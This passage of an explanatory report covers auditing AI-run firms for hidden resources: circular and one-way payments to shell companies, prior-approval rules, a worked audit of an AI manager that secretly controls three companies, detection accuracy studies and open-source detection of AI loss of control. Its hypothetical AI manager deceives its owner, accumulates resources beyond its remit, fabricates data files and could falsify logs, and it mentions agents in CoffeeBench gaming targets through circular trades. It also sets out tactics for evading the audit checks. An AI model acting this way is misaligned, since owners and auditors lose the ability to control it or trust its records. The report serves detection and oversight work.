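The test would miss resources that never belonged to the firm, such as a loan that Crest took out in its own name or an agent's trading profits. It would also miss a second account in the bakery's own name, unless the auditor counted money as having left the firm once Hall could not see it.

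### Why one-way payments deserve more attention

The test shows why circular payments are poor evidence of hidden capacity. Suppose the bakery pays Crest $48,000 and Crest spends all, most or none of it on the bakery's bread.

| | Paid to Crest | Returned to the bakery | Left at Crest | Added to the bakery's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Partial circle | $48,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
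| One-way fee | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 | $0 |

An AI manager that wanted hidden capacity would have the bakery pay Crest a one-way fee, because Crest would keep all the money and the bakery's results would look only slightly worse. If Crest instead returned the money by buying from the bakery, the bakery's sales would look higher, but Crest would have nothing left to spend. That arrangement suits a manager with a target to meet, which is why the agents in CoffeeBench used it.

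Circular payments can still build hidden capacity. If the shell company Crest receives a new $48,000 on the first of each month and sends back the previous $48,000 on the second, it always has at least $48,000 in its account, even though every payment appears to be returned. A lender might also take the regular payments as evidence that Crest is a real business. An auditor should therefore check Crest's lowest balance over several months as well as the total it sent back.

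One-way payments are a much larger category, since nearly every ordinary purchase is one. Services are a better place for an auditor to start than goods, because they are harder for people at the firm to see arrive. A driver delivers flour and a baker notices if it is missing, but a forecast, a software licence or an hour of computing involves no physical delivery. The first payments to check are those for such services from suppliers that the AI manager chose alone and that no human at the firm has dealt with.

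### What cheap companies do to the odds

A sceptic who accepts the rest of this could still object that new companies will soon be useless to an auditor as a warning sign. If honest owners follow Crawford's advice, new entities that no one outside the firm can explain will be common.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI-run firms are building hidden capacity, and that half of those 100 have an unexplained new entity. The sign's usefulness then depends on how many of the 9,900 honest firms also have one.

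| Honest firms with the sign | Number of honest firms | Number of bad firms | Chance that a firm with the sign is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 50 | 9.2% |
| 40% | 3,960 | 50 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 1.0% |

If 5% of honest firms form new companies, finding a new company raises the chance of a problem from 1% to about 9%, and an auditor would investigate 11 firms for each bad one. At 40%, the chance barely rises, and the auditor would investigate 80 firms for each bad one. At 50%, the chance stays at 1%, so the sign doesn't help the auditor. Above 50%, a new company would count slightly in a firm's favour.

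Idle identities and sudden batches of new ones would be little use as warning signs in the ERC-8004 registries, which anyone can join, because both are common there. By May 2026 the registries held more than 170,000 agent identities. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of the identities on each blockchain had a valid registration file and at least one working service. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, or 48% of the total there.

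Filing fees and the bank's identity check have kept companies from reaching that point. Nobody has measured what share of AI-run firms form a company for each agent, and it could be below 5% or above 40%. But the cost of forming a company is falling, so the number of new companies becomes a weaker warning sign for auditors each year.

Concealing a company remains a warning sign even when companies are cheap to form, because the low cost gives an honest firm more reason to have many companies but no more reason to hide one.

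### Prior approval for each entity

The principal can make the sign useful again by changing what honest firms do. Suppose Hall requires her AI manager to get her approval before it forms, buys or takes control of any entity. Each request gives the entity's name, purpose and owner, the people and agents who can operate its accounts, a spending limit and a closing date. Hall keeps the list of approvals where the AI manager cannot edit it. An undeclared entity is then the warning sign, regardless of how many declared ones the bakery has.

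Suppose all 10,000 firms adopt the rule, and 100 of them are bad. Auditors find an undeclared entity at 30% of the bad firms and at 0.5% of the honest ones, where the AI manager forgot to ask. That makes 30 bad firms and about 50 honest ones, so a firm with an undeclared entity has a 38% chance of being bad. The result is the same whether honest firms form one company a year or fifty, provided they declare them.

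The figures are invented, but they show that the rule works only if honest AI managers ask nearly every time. If 5% of honest firms had an undeclared entity, the chance that a flagged firm is bad would fall to about 6%. The rule would also miss 70 of the 100 bad firms, which either hid the entity well or did not use one.

Approval also gives an outside auditor something to check. The PCAOB already has auditors compare related-party transactions with the firm's approval policy, but if a firm has no policy on new entities, auditors would have nothing to compare an entity with.

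Knobel, of Tax Justice Network, proposes in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) that governments should require a human to take part in forming a company, perhaps by appearing in person and accepting liability. The check would apply again whenever the company changed hands, because an AI could otherwise buy a shelf company. Hall's rule covers purchases for the same reason. But a government check would establish only that some human had agreed to the company, not that Hall had.

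*ZAPs* cites an old computer science result by Douceur that, without an outside check on who people are, a system open to everyone can make fake identities harder to create but cannot prevent them. A principal's list of approvals does not prevent them either, but it gives the auditor a short list of entities that ought to exist.

If the AI manager sent Hall 40 requests a month, she would probably approve most of them unread. Marino and Juels also warn that agents might deceive people into rubber-stamping. One remedy would be to approve a standard type of company in advance, such as one that is wholly owned by the parent, appears in the combined accounts and can spend no more than $5,000. Hall would then need to read only the requests that departed from that standard.

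A rule that covered only companies would leave an AI manager free to use a wallet, a prepaid balance or another agent, so the same list should cover those too. Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that would tie every AI agent to an identified person or company, and advise organisations to deal only with registered agents. Reid and colleagues suggest limits on an agent's total spending and on the number of agents it can create. For cryptocurrency, Marino and Juels recommend research into wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, so that Hall would have to approve the payment itself.

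## A worked audit of an AI-run firm

An auditor who suspects that an AI manager is hiding resources can trace the firm's payments and check what its suppliers delivered. A computer can quickly find money that leaves the firm and comes back, but finding money that stays with a hidden supplier takes longer. Research on tax fraud and money laundering suggests that automated searches also flag many honest firms.

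Suppose firm A sells an online booking service to hairdressers. An AI manager runs the firm for a human owner and buys from 400 suppliers, from hosting companies to freelance designers. The AI manager also secretly directs three other companies, B, C and D.

Over nine days in March, A pays B $120,000 for software, B pays C $114,000, and C pays A $108,000 for subscriptions to the booking service. Separately, A pays D $15,000 a month for "data services". After eight months, D has received $120,000, and none of it has come back to A.

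The PCAOB requires auditors to question management near the start of an audit. Firm A's auditor questions the AI manager last, because early questions could reveal what the auditor is looking for and give the AI manager time to create records. If Firm A were a listed company, the auditor would also have to question the AI manager at the start, but could keep those questions routine.

### Listing the entities

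The owner's list of approved companies and accounts has three entries. To check the list, the auditor searches company registers for the names and addresses of A and its owner. The owner asks banks and payment services to list every account in either name, and the auditor reads A's tax filings and letters for unfamiliar companies and tax numbers.

The search finds one undeclared account, which holds $40. The AI manager opened it when A's usual payment service failed. The search misses B, C and D because the AI manager paid strangers to put their names on the forms.

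### Matching companies that look separate

The auditor next compares the addresses, bank accounts, formation dates and digital keys of A's suppliers and customers. A shared detail may mean that the same party controls the companies that share it, but coincidences are common in a large group.

The 400 suppliers alone make 79,800 possible pairs. If their formation dates are spread evenly over ten years, about 22 pairs will share a date by chance. Suppose 40 of the suppliers use the same registered agent, which gives them the same address. Those 40 make only 780 pairs, and the chance that any pair shares a date is about one in five. Two shared details are therefore much stronger evidence than one, unless the agent registers companies in batches.

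B and C were formed on the same date through the same agent, and B's invoice and C's order were signed with the same digital key. A more careful AI manager would have used a different key for each. The comparison also links two honest design firms that share an address and a bank account because a married couple owns both. It misses D, which the AI manager formed a year earlier through another agent, with a different bank and key.

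### Searching for cycles

The auditor then draws the payments as a directed graph, in which each company is a point and each payment is an arrow labelled with its date and amount. A cycle is a path that follows the arrows and ends where it began.

The computer starts from each payment that A made and follows later payments onward. To limit coincidental matches, the auditor accepts a cycle only if the money returns within 14 days and each payment is at least 85% of the one before. The payments through B and C qualify because each company passed on about 95% of what it received.

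A's bank records show money going to B and money arriving from C, but not B's payment to C, so the payments don't form a cycle in the graph. The auditor therefore treats the matched companies, B and C, as one. The graph then shows $120,000 leaving A and $108,000 returning nine days later.

A bank or tax office can see more of the graph. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) used artificial bank records created at IBM. It found that banks generally detected laundering more accurately when they pooled their transactions than when each searched only its own.

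The search also flags an honest wholesaler, which sold $9,000 of advertising to A and bought $8,600 of subscriptions in the same fortnight. Stricter limits would flag fewer honest firms but be easier to evade. *Tide* (Van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) describes a program that generates artificial bank records. One of its laundering patterns sends money through four to seven entities, with a delay of one to five days at each step. The slowest versions take more than three weeks, so a 14-day limit would miss them.

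Cycles can also hide other dealings. *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system* (Mathews, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) studies dealers in Telangana, India, who hid their under-reported trades among fake sales to one another. Its algorithm exposes the under-reported trades by removing the fake cycles, starting with those whose amounts are most nearly equal.

Subtracting $108,000 from each of the three payments leaves $12,000 going from A to B and $6,000 going from B to C, so B and C each kept $6,000.

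### How the cycle raises profit

A has lost $12,000 in cash, but it can still report a profit on these deals if it records the software as an asset, as the bakery did with its forecasting fee. Suppose A spreads the $120,000 over five years and the extra subscriptions cost nothing to supply.

| Effect on A's profit | Software recorded as an expense | Software recorded as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to C | +$108,000 | +$108,000 |
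| Software cost in the first year | −$120,000 | −$24,000 |
| **First-year profit** | **−$12,000** | **+$84,000** |
| Software cost in the next four years | $0 | −$96,000 |
| **Total over five years** | **−$12,000** | **−$12,000** |

Recording the software as an asset raises first-year profit by $96,000. The cost then reduces profit by $24,000 in each of the next four years, so the AI manager would need new circular trades to keep reported profit from falling. The auditor can stop this by finding out what the software is worth. If it is worthless, A has to write off the remaining cost at once.

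### Net flows and deliveries

A net flow is what A paid a company minus what it received from that company.

| Company | A paid | A received | Net outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| C | $0 | $108,000 | −$108,000 |
| B and C combined | $120,000 | $108,000 | $12,000 |
| D | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |

Combining B and C exposed the cycle, but here it makes them look almost harmless. The auditor should therefore calculate net flows both ways.

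A also pays most honest suppliers more than it receives from them, so the auditor narrows the list. Sixty suppliers each received more than $50,000 net from A. Of these, 20 sell services that leave no physical trace. The AI manager chose eight of the 20, including B and D, on its own, and no human at A has ever dealt with any of the eight.

For each of the eight suppliers, the auditor asks what arrived and whether A used it. A's folders contain eight monthly data files labelled with D's name, but according to the hosting company's records, A's AI manager created them all and nothing arrived from D. B supplied software, but it is a lightly edited copy of a free program. Five others delivered real work. The last, a consultant, gave advice by telephone, and A has no record of it.

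The AI manager could have defeated this test by having D send useful data. The auditor would then have to ask whether the data was worth $15,000 a month and who controlled D.

### Confirming with outsiders

The PCAOB's confirmation standard, *AS 2310*, requires auditors to choose what to confirm, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly. A's AI manager runs the firm's email, so the auditor uses a separate account and looks up each address independently. A reply that comes from an unexpected address, or lacks a signature or a copy of the original request, may have been intercepted.

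An auditor who asks D to confirm that it received $15,000 a month tells D which figure to give. A blank form asking how much D received may produce better evidence, though fewer companies reply to blank forms.

The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether the company replying has a reason to mislead them. D replies that it received $120,000 from A, which is true but does not show who controls D. Even a letter that seems to come from a bank can be false, as Wirecard's auditor discovered. For A's own accounts, the auditor can check the balances on the bank's secure website.

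The consultant clears up one suspicion by sending notes and an itemised telephone bill. To find out who controls D, the auditor contacts its registered owner, a student who had accepted $200 to be named as the owner. The student authorises D's bank to answer the auditor's questions. The bank reports that only one access key can move D's money, and the auditor finds that key in the AI manager's private storage. D has spent $85,000 on computing power and has $35,000 left.

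D therefore meets the combined test for hidden capacity, because money left A, the AI manager still controls that money, and nobody told the owner. If the student had refused, the auditor might have needed a court order to prove who controlled D.

### Questioning the AI manager

The auditor first copies A's records, and the owner suspends the AI manager's power to make payments. The auditor then asks the manager to list every company, account, wallet, key and prepaid balance that it can use or direct. The auditor mentions B, C and D only after the manager answers.

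The auditor already knows much of the answer, so an omission is informative. But under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, questioning a company's staff does not provide enough evidence on its own. The auditor would need to check even a confession, because AI agents also make false statements by mistake.

### What each test found

| Test | B and C | D | Honest parties flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
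| Lists from outside records | Missed | Missed | None, but one forgotten account |
| Matching | Found both | Missed | 2 |
| Cycle search | Found both | Missed | 1 |
| Net flows | Found B | Found | 6 |
| Deliveries | Found B | Found | 1 |

An auditor who stopped after the cycle search would have found the missing $12,000 and overlooked a payment stream ten times as large.

The net-flow test shows why an error rate needs a careful definition. It flagged eight suppliers, six of which were honest. Its false-positive rate was 1.5%, since there were 398 honest suppliers, but 75% of its flags were wrong.

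### Accuracy on tax data

Tax offices can see many firms' invoices, so their data is useful for testing these searches. But few studies report how often the searches flag honest firms.

Mathews and colleagues tested their algorithm on eight dealers whom officials already knew to be circular traders. Officials used the results to calculate that the dealers had evaded more than 85% of their tax. A test on known offenders cannot show how many honest dealers the algorithm would flag. In *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading in Goods and Services Tax*, Mehta, Bhargava and colleagues (2022) searched 77.8 million invoices from 388,448 Telangana taxpayers. They found several groups of circular traders but gave no accuracy figures.

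Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues (2021) provide better figures, from Bulgaria. In *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud*, they combined information about individual firms with the network of trades among 312,762 taxpayers to try to predict which taxpayers would join the tax agency's high-risk list for the first time in December 2017.

| Taxpayers flagged | Newly listed as high-risk | Share of flags not newly listed |
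|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 500 | More than 120 | Up to 76% |
| 2,000 | More than 140 | Up to 93% |

With 200 flags, half appeared to be errors, though those 100 were only about 0.03% of all taxpayers. Some may have been correct, since the agency could have missed some fraud. Being on the list doesn't prove fraud either.

False alarms do more harm when inspectors are scarce. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2019), in *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning*, describe bogus firms that exist only on paper and make money by falsely reporting transactions with genuine firms. Delhi has limited staff to inspect suspects, so a visit to an honest firm takes time that could have gone to finding a bogus one.

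Different models can also produce very different lists of suspects. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) applied two models to about 7.6 million taxpayers. One flagged 149,921 and the other 128,227, but only 43,650 taxpayers were on both lists. That is about 17 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the taxpayers on each list were not on the other. Both models were trained on the same list of known evaders, so the overlap is not fully independent evidence.

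Detecting shell companies accurately may still achieve little. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, used a model to choose firms for inspection in an Indian state. The model identified non-existent firms accurately, but the inspections did not significantly increase tax recovery or the number of fake registrations cancelled. The researchers blamed selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures. Similarly, finding D helps A's owner only if someone can freeze D's account or recover the money.

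### Accuracy on laundering data

Real bank records are confidential, so researchers often test laundering detectors on artificial records, where they know which transactions are criminal. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are laundering, and recall is the share of laundering transactions that the detector flags. An F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* included the number of cycles among the inputs to some of its models. The best F1 score was about 66% on data where laundering was more common and 28% where it was rarer. Training a model on the first kind of data before using it on the second raised the lower score to 37%.

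Van den Beukel and colleagues found that most models had a precision of 2% to 12% on Tide's data, so at least 88% of those models' flags were wrong. They also cite false-positive rates often above 95% for the fixed rules banks have traditionally used.

Bayes' rule explains why such low precision is normal when crime is rare. If one transaction in 1,000 is laundering, a detector that flags 1% of the legitimate ones produces about ten false alarms for every crime. Investigators can raise precision by checking only the most suspicious transactions, but they will then miss more laundering.

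*AMLNet* (2025) reports 84% precision and 97% recall, but on artificial data that the same project generated. A detector may do well on such data because its designers also decided what laundering would look like.

Researchers also disagree about how realistic the artificial data is. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes the number of laundering accounts in IBM's data as unrealistically high. The study that introduced the data compared two laundering patterns in one version of it with records from an Italian bank and found a similar rate, about one transaction in 21,000. Both could be right, because the criticism is about accounts and the comparison is about transactions.

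### AI models as auditors

An auditor could use an AI model to read all of A's contracts and reports. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models judged material from US enforcement cases involving 84 companies.

| Task | Cases | GPT-5.5 | Best score | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether managers' explanation of a result is misleading | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
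| Decide whether a passage from a company report is misleading | 294 | 4.1% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Choose among five kinds of manipulation | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% | 37.3% |

The perfect scores on the first task mean little, because every explanation in it was misleading. Every passage in the second task was misleading too, so neither task measures how often a model would accuse an honest company.

GPT-5.5 recognised only 12 of the 294 misleading passages. But the models saw each passage alone, while the correct answers relied on what investigators discovered later. A human reader might also have found many of the passages harmless, so the low scores partly reflect how little a well-written report reveals.

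The same would be true of D's contract, which looks like any other contract for data. An AI model would be more likely to expose D if the auditor also gave it the bank statements and the hosting company's records. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

### Which evidence the AI manager can change

The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable if it comes from an independent source, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. In an AI-run firm, the auditor should also ask whether the AI manager could have written or altered the evidence. The table lists evidence from strongest to weakest.

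| Evidence | Can the AI manager write it? | Can the AI manager alter it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and cloud records viewed at their source | Only by making a real payment or running a real task | No |
| Direct replies from unconnected outsiders | No | No |
| Entries in a company register | Yes, by filing a form | Only by filing another form |
| Invoices and statements in A's files | Yes | Yes |
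| Its own logs and accounts | Yes | Yes, unless someone else holds a copy |
| Its answers to questions | Yes | Yes |

A reply from D belongs in the last row, since the AI manager can write it. The usual ranking would treat D as an outside source until someone discovered the connection, and this is the biggest difference between the two rankings.

The auditor also needs to check outside documents that come through A's files. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB requires auditors to test whether the company has modified such documents when they are electronic, or to test the company's controls over them. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the document unreliable. A's auditor would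 find that hard to conclude, because the AI manager receives and stores every file.

PCAOB's *Broker-Dealer Audit Focus* (2026) reports that some auditors of securities brokers failed to compare charges between affiliates with the written agreements, and others did not check whether an affiliate could pay what it owed. The report suggests comparing the broker's figures with the affiliate's own records. At A this would achieve little, because the AI manager also writes B's records.

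#### Logs that the AI manager keeps itself

Delaware's draft bill would require an AI manager to record every action it takes. Sending each entry immediately to storage that the AI manager cannot edit would stop it from changing the entry later, but it could still write a false entry or leave one out.

The log is most useful when compared with outside records. If an entry in A's log for 12 March reads "received data from D" but the hosting company's records show that nothing arrived, the entry is false. A payment on the bank statement with no matching log entry would be equally worth investigating.

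Log entries that count against the AI manager are more believable. If the log recorded that the manager had created D's access key, the auditor could give that entry considerable weight, because a manager trying to hide D would have no reason to invent it.

### Detection from outside the firm

A journalist or researcher could not demand A's bank statements. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, examined whether open-source intelligence could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available information, such as company filings, internet records and published code.

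The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 14 experts. They considered an agent that escapes and gathers resources on its own, and one that an institution deploys legitimately but that exceeds its limits. A's AI manager is closer to the second, which the researchers consider more urgent because it requires no new capabilities.

The study lists 12 traces that such systems might leave and rates how easy each is to observe and how much it would reveal. Four of them bear on A:

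| Trace | Ease of observing | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of the system | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

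Public filings could show that D exists, but probably not that A pays it. The traffic would reveal more if D used its computing power to run agents, because the most capable models run at a small number of cloud providers. But those providers hold the best records, and an agent running on its own hardware would leave fewer traces for outsiders to find. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

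They also state that their methods "have not been validated against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed". They cite a monitoring project that has documented hundreds of cases of deception and other worrying behaviour by AI systems, but do not count these as confirmed losses of control. Their ratings are therefore expert judgements, not based on measured detection or false-positive rates. Researchers could begin to measure those rates by planting companies like D among honest AI-run firms and asking investigators to find them.
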